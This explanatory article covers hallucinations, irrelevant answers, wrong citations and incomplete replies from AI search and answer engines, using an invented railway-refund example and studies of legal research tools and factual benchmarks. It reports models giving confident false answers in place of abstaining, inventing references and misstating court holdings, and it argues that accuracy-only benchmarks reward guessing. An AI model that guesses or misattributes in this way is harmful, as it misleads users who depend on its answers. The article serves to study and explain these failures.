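# Hallucinations, irrelevant answers, missing attributions and incomplete responses when language models are used to find information

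## How a language model answers a search question

An answer engine replies to a search question with a written answer, usually with links to web pages. It uses a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text, to write the answer one small piece at a time. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, and ChatGPT's web search both work this way. These answers can state something false, fail to address the question, omit or misstate the sources of their claims, or leave out something the person needed.

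The use of generative AI to find information has grown quickly. In a survey of nine countries, 38% of respondents had used it for this purpose in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024 (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. It also reports that 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier, though people may partly be noticing them more. Six in ten US adults say they read the summaries (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Google's conversational search, AI Mode, has more than a billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Requests for information made up an average of 40% of what users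 typed in the chat logs examined in *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

### What the reader hands over

In an invented example, a traveller asks about a railway called Northline: "My train was 70 minutes late. What can I get back?" Two web documents, also invented, are relevant. Source A is Northline's current rules. Passengers get a full refund once a train is 60 minutes late, but they must claim within 28 days on an online form, and season tickets are not refunded. Source B is an old forum post whose author writes that refunds start at 120 minutes.

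A conventional search engine would return links to both, probably among dozens of others. The traveller would look at the addresses and dates, guess that the railway's own page is more reliable than an old post, open it, find the 60-minute threshold, perhaps read on to the exclusions, and stop when satisfied. An answer engine does all of this itself and returns a paragraph. The traveller no longer decides which documents matter, which to believe, what to do when they disagree, which details deserve space, or when to stop looking.

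A list of search results lets the reader see that A and B disagree and decide between them. The list isn't neutral, though, because the search engine chooses which pages to index and which to put on top, and it does not fully disclose how. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer engine as a combination of two opaque systems, a search engine and a generative model. It also uses another researcher's phrase, "sealed knowledge", to describe the resulting single, authoritative reply, which is detached from the contexts its parts came from.

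"Sealed" is a slight overstatement, since the traveller can still click the links. But they lead only to pages the system selected. If the reply cites Source B, the traveller can't tell from it that Source A exists.

Written answers also leave out the cues people use to judge a page. Venkit and colleagues recall that Google's system advised users to put glue on their pizza after treating sarcastic material from the web as fact. Someone who read that material on its original page would have had a fair chance of recognizing the sarcasm.

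### From question to cited answer

Answer engines typically use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents and the model then writes an answer from them. Google's guide for website owners also calls this "grounding". The process has five steps.

The system turns the user's question into search queries, which can differ a good deal from what the user typed. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking over the results, for something narrower, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The queries can also use facts absent from the question. ChatGPT may estimate the user's location from their IP address, or use a saved memory that the user is vegan when the question only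 mentions restaurants.

Google's systems generate several related queries at once, a technique the company calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system may also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. In the Northline case, a query like "Northline delay refund 70 minutes" would probably find the threshold. The system would run a second query about season tickets only if it allowed for the possibility that this traveller has one.

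**Searching.** The system then sends the queries to a search index. Google uses its existing ranking systems, and ChatGPT sometimes uses outside search providers. A page missing from the index cannot reach the answer this way. OpenAI tells site owners to allow its crawler, the program that collects pages, if they want to appear in ChatGPT's results. Google likewise requires a page to be in its index. If Northline's web team has blocked the crawler, the forum post may be the only relevant document the system finds. The answer will then lack the current rules, however carefully the model writes it.

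**Choosing passages.** A model can process only a limited amount of text, and more text takes longer and costs more, so the system passes along only part of what it found. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a low, medium or high setting for how much material from the search results reaches the model. The search tool also returns a limited amount by default, but developers can lift that limit for long research. Models that reason in steps before replying can open a page and search within it.

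Users never see this stage, but it has a large effect on the answer. If Northline puts the 60-minute threshold in its first paragraph and the season-ticket exclusion in its ninth, a short excerpt will include the threshold but leave out the exclusion.

**Writing.** The system now assembles a prompt, the text the model responds to. According to Venkit and colleagues, the prompt contains the user's query, the retrieved sources, and an instruction to write a long, self-contained answer based on those sources. The model can still draw on what it absorbed in training, some of it noisy or outdated, and Venkit and colleagues note that earlier research had only limited success in confining models to the documents in the prompt. A given sentence about Northline may therefore be based on Source A, Source B, training, or a mix of them, and its wording won't show which.

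**Attaching citations.** A few definitions matter here:

- A *claim* is one checkable statement within an answer.
- A *source* is a document from which the system draws a claim, or to which it credits one.
- A *citation* is the link or reference that ties the claim to the source.
- A claim is *supported* if its cited source bears it out, whether or not the claim is true.

"Refunds start at 120 minutes", with a link to Source B, is a supported claim and a false one.

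OpenAI's search tool returns each citation to developers as a web address, a title, and two numbers that mark where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. None of these records whether the page supports that part of the answer. OpenAI warns on its help page that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises users to open the source to check whether it supports the answer.

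According to the developer guide, a model often consults more pages than it cites. The links in the text cover only what the guide calls "the most relevant references". Developers can request the complete list of pages consulted, and ChatGPT's Sources button shows some further links.

### From memory, from one search, or from many

A model can also skip the search and answer from memory, giving whatever reply the patterns it learned in training make likely. If the training text held twenty forum complaints about Northline's 120-minute rule and one copy of the current terms, the model could plausibly answer "120 minutes". The training text might also predate the current rules. Because the model retrieved no document, it has no source it can accurately cite.

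RAG changes this by giving the model relevant documents when someone asks a question. The answer can then reflect a rule that Northline changed last week, and readers can check it against the documents. But RAG doesn't guarantee that the documents are good evidence or that the model will keep to them. When Venkit and colleagues tested three answer engines in 2024, they still found frequent hallucination and inaccurate citation.

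It can be hard to tell whether a model answered from memory or searched the web. ChatGPT may search automatically when it would help. In OpenAI's main developer interface, the model can also choose whether to search, while some of the company's specialised models always do. Two similar questions might therefore get one answer from memory and one from the web. Links are a good sign that the model searched, but an answer without them may also have come from a search, since OpenAI says only that searched responses "may include citations".

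A research agent searches repeatedly, analysing the results of each search to decide whether to continue and what to search for next. OpenAI contrasts this with the simplest kind of web search, in which the model passes along what the search tool returns without any planning. OpenAI markets an extended form of agent search as deep research. The model often draws on hundreds of sources, and according to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide, a task can take tens of minutes.

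An agent could help the traveller by detecting that A and B disagree, comparing their dates, and running another search on season tickets before writing anything. A single-pass system can't search again, so if its first search returns only the forum post, it writes its answer from that post. But the agent still ends with the same two steps, in which a model composes the sentences and attaches the links. A long report based on two hundred pages is also far more work to check than a paragraph based on two pages.

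### Four faulty replies to one question

A sound reply to the traveller would link to Source A and read, "A full refund, unless you have a season ticket. Claim on Northline's online form within 28 days." Each reply below differs from this one in its own way.

| Fault | Reply | Link given | Relation that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "A full refund and a £20 voucher, unless you have a season ticket. Claim on Northline's online form within 28 days." | Source A | Claim to world: Northline offers no voucher |
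| Irrelevant answer | "Northline takes claims on an online form, within 28 days." | Source A | Answer to question: the traveller asked what they could get back, and this explains how to claim |
| Missing attribution | "A full refund, unless you have a season ticket. Claim on Northline's online form within 28 days." | Source B | Claim to source: the forum post contains none of this and contradicts the refund |
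| Incomplete answer | "A full refund." | Source A | Answer to everything that needed saying: the deadline and the season-ticket exclusion are gone |

A hallucination here means a false statement presented as fact that has no basis in the sources the system used. The voucher is a hallucination because it doesn't exist and neither document mentions one. The link to Source A makes the voucher look official without supporting it, so the reply also breaks the relation between claim and source. That relation can also fail in a reply with no hallucination. Every word in the missing-attribution row is true, and a traveller who trusts it will get the money. But a traveller who clicks the link will find a stranger writing that refunds start at 120 minutes, and may well give up a valid claim.

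Another possible reply is "Nothing. Refunds start at 120 minutes," with a link to Source B. This is false and would cost the traveller a refund, but it is not a hallucination in this narrow sense, because a source the system used contains it. People who apply the word to any false output would count it. The narrower definition is useful because it separates errors that arise at different steps and need different repairs. The system added the voucher while writing the answer, but the 120-minute error arose earlier, when the system chose an old post over the current terms. A checker that compared each sentence with its cited page would catch the voucher but miss the 120-minute error.

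The same checker would also pass the irrelevant answer and the incomplete one, since every claim in both is true and supported. An irrelevant answer does not address what the user needed to know. An incomplete answer may address it directly, but it leaves the user with a false impression by omitting a fact, condition or viewpoint. The two can be hard to tell apart, and the online-form reply is arguably a borderline case.

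They tend to cause harm in different ways, however. A traveller who receives only the instructions about the form can see that the question is still open and ask again. Nothing in the answer "A full refund" shows that it is incomplete. It is adequate for someone with a single ticket who claims the next morning, but a season-ticket holder will fill in the form for nothing, and someone who waits until the fifth week will lose money that Northline owed them. The traveller's question did not mention the type of ticket, so a system has to state the exclusion or ask which ticket they hold to avoid misleading them.

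## Hallucination: false statements presented as fact

Researchers and companies use "hallucination" for several faults, so a system's hallucination rate can vary widely with the definition. Most definitions depend on whether a claim is true and whether its source supports it. The table sorts four claims about Northline, the invented railway, by these two properties. In this example, Northline does pay refunds within 14 days, although neither its current rules (Source A) nor the old forum post (Source B) mentions this.

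| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "You get a full refund once a train is 60 minutes late," with a link to Source A | "Refunds start at 120 minutes," with a link to Source B |
| **Unsupported** | "Northline pays refunds within 14 days," with a link to Source A | "You also get a £20 voucher," with a link to Source A |

Factuality definitions depend on whether a claim is true of the world, so they cover the right-hand column. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, defining a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. By this definition, the 120-minute claim and the voucher are hallucinations, but the 14-day claim isn't.

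Faithfulness definitions compare a claim with the documents the system was working from, so they cover the bottom row. They suit tasks like summarising, where the job is to report what a document contains. Under these definitions, the true 14-day claim is a hallucination and the false 120-minute claim is not.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) combine the two in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools. They count a response as hallucinated if it makes a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement, which covers three of the four cells. They would class the 14-day claim as incomplete rather than hallucinated if it had no link, because it would no longer assert anything false about a source.

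Some companies have used "hallucination" much more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Magesh and colleagues found that this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. None of the four Northline claims would count as a hallucination under that definition.

The narrow definition given earlier, a falsehood with no basis in the system's sources, covers only the voucher. It doesn't quite match the bottom-right cell, though. If the 120-minute claim linked to Source A, it would belong in that cell because it would be false and unsupported by its citation. But it wouldn't meet the narrow definition, because the system would be repeating an error from Source B.

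### Four hard cases

Google's advice to put glue on pizza came from sarcastic material on the web. Whether it was a hallucination in the narrow sense depends on what makes a page a "basis" for a claim. A checker that only compares text would pass the advice because the words were on the page, even though the person who wrote them wasn't asserting them. It seems better to count a page as a basis only if a competent reader would take it to assert the claim, since a joke gives nobody a reason to believe what it says. By that standard, the advice was a hallucination, but repeating the forum poster's sincere mistake about 120 minutes was not.

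An outdated rule is harder to classify. If a system retrieves Northline's terms from three years ago and repeats them, the claim is false today but has a basis in a source, so the fault lies in the choice of document. If the model produces the same sentence without retrieving anything, the sentence is a hallucination in the narrow sense, even if the old terms were in its training text, though the traveller loses the refund either way. Magesh and colleagues found a real example in LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI. It answered an abortion-law question with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The citation led to a different case that was real and still in force, and whose text described *Casey*.

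An answer to a question with a false premise can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the traveller asks, "How do I claim the £20 voucher?" and the reply is "Northline takes claims on an online form, within 28 days." That is true of refunds, but there is no voucher, and the traveller will now expect one. The premise should count as one of the answer's claims, because the reply makes sense only if the voucher exists. Systems sometimes also elaborate on the false premise. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided.

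The last case is a guess that happens to be true. If a model with no relevant document correctly answers "60 minutes", it has not hallucinated under the narrow definition, because the statement is true. A faithfulness definition would still count the answer as a hallucination. That has some merit, because a system that guesses will be wrong on some other question, and the reader can't tell which answers were lucky. The narrow definition works well for judging a single answer, but judging a system also requires knowing how often it answers without evidence.

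### How training produces false statements

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text so that it gives high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust it to be a useful assistant. Some false statements come from pretraining, because people write false things and the model learns to reproduce them. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true.

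A language model can state falsehoods when facts don't follow a pattern it can learn. It can learn to spell from examples because the same spellings recur, but birthdays have no such pattern. From many sentences about birthdays, a model can learn that a date belongs at the end, but not the birthday of someone whose date is missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Some researchers call such arbitrary, unstable answers "confabulation", according to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

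Language models can also invent references that follow the form of real ones. Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, put 160 questions about agriculture to an early version of ChatGPT and asked for evidence. It produced 450 references, of which 86% did not exist. Many of the invented references named a real journal and gave a volume and issue that matched the year, but no article with that title existed.

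The formal argument turns the writing of true sentences into a sorting problem. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random errors. Someone sorts the pile using the model's own probabilities, accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

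Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of erroneous ones. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is only 2/364, since there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at that threshold, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. When a fact has no pattern, sorting is close to guessing, with an error rate near one half, and the formula then puts the error rate when writing near 100%.

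A second result, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), estimates how often this will happen from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. It uses an idea from Alan Turing that if many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times in the text, so the bound gives no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

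The theory doesn't cover every hallucination. People mention a published article in many places, so references should rarely be one-off facts, yet models have often invented them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this and suggests that it happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A better model can sometimes overcome limits of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counted correctly.

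None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their bound applies to pretrained models that match the statistics of their training text. Post-training can break that match by teaching a model to abstain, meaning to reply that it does not know or cannot find the answer. Post-training has only partly succeeded, and the reason needs explaining.

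### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests score answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

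When models are scored only on accuracy, one that guesses whenever it is unsure will beat an otherwise identical one that says it doesn't know. Something similar happened on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

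The proposed remedy is to state the cost of a mistake in the question itself. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, t, and announces that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, but its formula gives 3, and so does the 2026 article.)

Suppose a model is 60% confident that Northline's refunds start at 60 minutes. If it answers, its average score is

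0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess made at 60% confidence averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. Under plain accuracy scoring, wrong answers carry no penalty, so the same guess averages 0.6 and abstaining still scores 0. At 80% confidence, answering is worthwhile under both rules, since it averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 even with the penalty. Answering has a positive average score exactly when the model's confidence is above t, the threshold set by the penalty. Under plain accuracy, t = 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

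In a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple remedy for hallucination looks worthwhile. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also reduced accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject the remedy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers tested. With a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had never answered.

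This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but weaker evidence that they cause the guessing, because the experiment compared ways of testing finished models, not models trained under different scoring rules. The four models also differed widely when no rule was stated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro about 1%, so developers evidently have some freedom to train models to abstain, whatever the leaderboards reward. Kalai and colleagues concede that their proposal is also limited in practice because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. For example, a traveller who types "What can I get back?" has not told the system how serious a wrong answer would be.

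### Why retrieval helps but does not cure

A model with a relevant document in its prompt doesn't have to rely on memory for a one-off fact. Several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that retrieval reduced hallucination, but in WILDSEEK, Ceron and colleagues found that search barely changed factuality.

In the simplest retrieval failure, the system never finds the right passage. Many systems rank documents by how closely their text resembles the query, but a close resemblance can be misleading. Magesh and colleagues think Lexis+ AI chose *Luther v. Locke* because the order used the word "judge" nine times and one party was named William Luther. A legal passage can also closely match the question but come from the wrong state or no longer be in force. A refund rule from another railway would mislead Northline's passengers in the same way.

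The passages a system retrieves may be relevant but not contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains the information needed to construct a plausible, definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

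Sufficient text gives a system grounds for an answer, but those grounds can be wrong. The forum post about Northline is sufficient on its own because it gives a definite threshold, but that threshold is false. The post and the current rules contradict each other, so together they are insufficient unless something else in them, such as their dates, shows which to follow.

Joren and colleagues used a model to rate whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question. Its ratings were correct for 93% of 115 examples labelled by people. The researchers then tested several 2024 models on three sets of questions. When the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. When it was sufficient, they did better but still made mistakes that better retrieval alone would not have removed, for example when they had to combine facts from several passages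 or do arithmetic.

Retrieval also made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the figure fell from 100% to 19%, and for GPT-4o only from 34% to 31%. Some of this change is intended, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But text that is merely related to the question may also have this effect. Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may raise a model's confidence, though they did not show that this was the cause.

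A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, as with yes-or-no questions, and many drew on what the models had learned in training. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the models chose to answer. These figures are for 2024 models and are out of date, but a system still needs some way to decide whether it has enough evidence to answer.

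A model may also repeat what it learned in training when the retrieved page contradicts it, such as stating the 120-minute threshold when the page gives the 60-minute rule. The user would then see a link to the correct page beside a claim that the page contradicts. Magesh and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, where a model that has seen a broad rule many times may apply it even when the retrieved text sets out an exception. They present this as a likely difficulty and did not measure how often it occurs.

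Right-or-wrong scoring still encourages guessing when a search fails. Under such scoring, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, and the proof holds for any language model, including one with a search tool.

### The legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers promised that retrieval would largely prevent hallucinations in the research tools they sold. A Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced them "to nearly zero" in one product. Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

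The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so that nobody could later select only the ones the tools answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every response by hand. Another grader independently labeled a sample of 48 responses and agreed with the final label 85% of the time.

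Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately, giving incomplete responses to 18%, and hallucinating on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which drew on a much smaller library of documents, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62% of its responses were incomplete and only about a fifth were accurate. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the journal version of the study, gives the same range of 17–33% for the three tools.

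All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but when the two Thomson Reuters tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison also put GPT-4 at some disadvantage, because its instructions included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which discourages the caution that prevents hallucinations.

Few of the errors were as crude as an invented case. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It also described a Nebraska Supreme Court decision as reversing a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law and cited the case that overturned it. A lawyer who clicked these links would find real cases on the right subject and have to read them closely to find the mistake.

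A response counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, so Westlaw's 33% rate does not mean that a third of its sentences were false. Its responses averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong. For someone who needs the whole answer to be right, though, the share of responses with any error is more useful than the share of false sentences.

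The products have changed since the tests. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The 2024 rates therefore don't describe those products.

The best later comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI. Law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product each came from. Counting only the questions each product answered, three specialist legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT, with web search on by default, scored 80%. Lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored lower than every product. On the overall score, which also covered citations and presentation, the lawyers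 got 69% and the products 74–78%.

These results suggest the technology improved a good deal in a year, but they can't show by how much. The questions, products and scoring all differed, and an 80% accuracy score does not imply a 20% hallucination rate, because graders could give partial credit. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the products that remained may be unusually good.

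Errors still occur in practice. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026 show how much a hallucination rate depends on its definition. SimpleQA counts an answer as wrong if it does not match the known correct answer, so it tests factuality. The models ran on default settings and were probably answering from memory, since many of the answers would be easy to look up. The published scores are the share of right answers and the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The approximate figures below are calculated from these scores.

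| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest rate of wrong answers as a share of all questions, but the highest as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Users can take the first rate as an estimate of how often they will get a false answer to questions like these. The second rate measures how often the model gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one, which Gemini 3 Pro almost always did.

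The second kind of rate produces alarming headlines. Live in the Future, a website, reports 2026 hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, a test of recalled knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. The 86% makes sense if it covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to those instead of abstaining. On that reading, GPT-5.5 gave a false answer to about 37% of all questions.

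Openly available models had similar trouble in a May 2026 test. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five of them, with no search tool among the settings. They counted an answer as wrong if it disagreed with the answer key and left abstentions out of the error rate. When the question was clear, 39% of answers were wrong. This rose to 52% when the researchers removed the detail that identified the subject, for example by replacing Geronimo's name with "this chief" in a question about his tribe. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only about a third of those cases. Three-quarters of all the wrong answers contained no word or phrase, such as "might" or "I think", to signal doubt.

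These rates are high partly because test writers choose obscure facts to separate strong models from weak ones. A traveller asking about a refund is usually asking something easier. All the models in these tests date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and companies have since released stronger ones. The tests also mainly measure models without a search engine. Deployed search tools make errors too, but their error rates depend on the pages they find as well as on the model.

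## Irrelevant answers: replies that miss the question

A reply can be true, current and correctly cited but still useless because it answers a different question. Saracevic (2007), reviewing three decades of work in information science, describes relevance as a relation between information and a context, such as a topic, a task or a person's situation. A reply's relevance therefore depends on the context it has to match.

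### Three levels of relevance

We can judge the relevance of a written answer at three levels. A reply is *on topic* if it concerns the same subject as the question. It is *responsive* if it answers the question the user asked. It *fits* if that answer applies to the user's situation.

Suppose a traveller whose Northline train was 70 minutes late asks what they can get back, and the model replies, "You can cancel a Northline ticket for a full refund until an hour before departure." Even if this is true, it doesn't answer the question, because the traveller has already made the journey. The reply is on topic and shares much of its vocabulary with the right answer, including "Northline", "ticket", "full refund" and "hour". Most people would notice the problem, but someone in a hurry might stop reading at "full refund".

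Suppose the reply is "Passengers get half their fare back after an hour's delay," which is the law in a neighbouring country where Northline doesn't run. This is responsive, since it gives an amount for a delay of that length, but it doesn't fit the traveller's situation. The traveller can discard the reply if it names the country, but will otherwise assume that the rule applies to Northline, which is false. The reply still isn't a hallucination in the narrow sense, because a source contains the rule.

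A system cannot fit its answer to facts it has no way of knowing. It is fairer to expect the system to fit its answer to whatever the question reveals, and to state its assumption wherever a different one would change the answer.

### Abstention, evasion and incompleteness

Some replies are relevant even though they don't answer the question. One example is an abstention, such as "I couldn't find Northline's rules on delays." The traveller knows the question is still unanswered and can look elsewhere. Another is a clarifying question, such as "Which type of ticket do you have?", which postpones the answer because it may depend on the ticket.

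An evasion is harder to classify. "Refund policies vary between operators and depend on the circumstances" is true and on topic, but it would suit almost any question about refunds. If the system had Northline's current rules in its prompt, it could have answered the question. It seems right to count this reply as irrelevant, since the traveller learns nothing about a 70-minute delay and nothing in the reply indicates that the question is still open. An incomplete answer such as "A full refund" is different because it addresses the question but omits the conditions.

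Grading answers on a single scale requires ranking these faults. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) used such a scale for a system that the telecoms company Orange was building to answer questions from its business documents. A factual, relevant answer with the right amount of detail scored 5. A factual answer that lacked useful information, or buried it in unimportant detail, scored 4. "I don't know" scored 3 if the reference answer contained the information, a false answer scored 2 and an off-topic answer scored 1. Two graders applied the scale to 96 answers, and their scores had a correlation of 0.85 (the maximum is 1).

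Ranking off-topic answers below false ones is a reasonable way to grade a system, since an off-topic answer doesn't even address the question, but it is a poor guide to harm. A traveller who reads about cancelling tickets will probably ask again, while one who reads the false answer "Nothing" may give up a refund.

### Questions that leave something out

An ambiguous question has more than one possible meaning, while an underspecified question may have a clear meaning but lack a detail that determines the answer, such as a traveller's type of ticket. In either case, a system can ask the user to clarify, answer for each likely case, or pick one interpretation. Picking one does little damage if the system says which it chose.

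The open models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely did that. When a question lacked a key detail, like the one about "this chief" with Geronimo's name removed, each of the five models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time (31.7–35.9%) and otherwise guessed. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated an assumption about the missing detail or noted that something was missing.

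The requests for clarification prevented few errors. When the detail was missing, correct answers fell from 59.9% of prompts to 31.8%, but wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%.

Some of those wrong answers may have been correct for a different person. The answer "Lakota" would have been right for Sitting Bull, but it would have been marked wrong because the answer key was for Geronimo. A user who had Geronimo in mind would come away with a false belief, and nothing in the reply would show that it was about someone else.

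Both graders initially marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers. They agreed closely, so the usual consistency check didn't reveal the problem. The researchers later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them replies to the underspecified questions. A test with the original labels would have penalised models for asking for clarification, much as accuracy scoring penalises them for abstaining.

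The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use, because few people ask about "this chief" without having mentioned one. The instructions also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. A tool that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome. Asking is most worthwhile when the likely interpretations lead to different answers and the system can't cover them briefly. For Northline, the system can cover them by adding "unless you have a season ticket".

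### Passages that resemble the question

A clear question can also get an irrelevant answer if the system retrieves text that resembles the question without answering it. It could easily retrieve Northline's page on cancellations, for example, because the page is about the right railway and uses similar words to the question.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure how misleading such a passage is. They gave a model a question and one passage that did not contain the answer, and told it to abstain if the passage had no answer. The score is

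distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model abstains

A score near 0 means the model almost certainly identifies the passage as unhelpful, while a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers anyway.

The irrelevant passages that search systems ranked highest tended to be the most distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. A better search system filters out the obviously irrelevant passages, so the ones that remain are those that look most like answers. Better search still helps by finding the right passage more often, but the irrelevant passages it does return are more likely to mislead.

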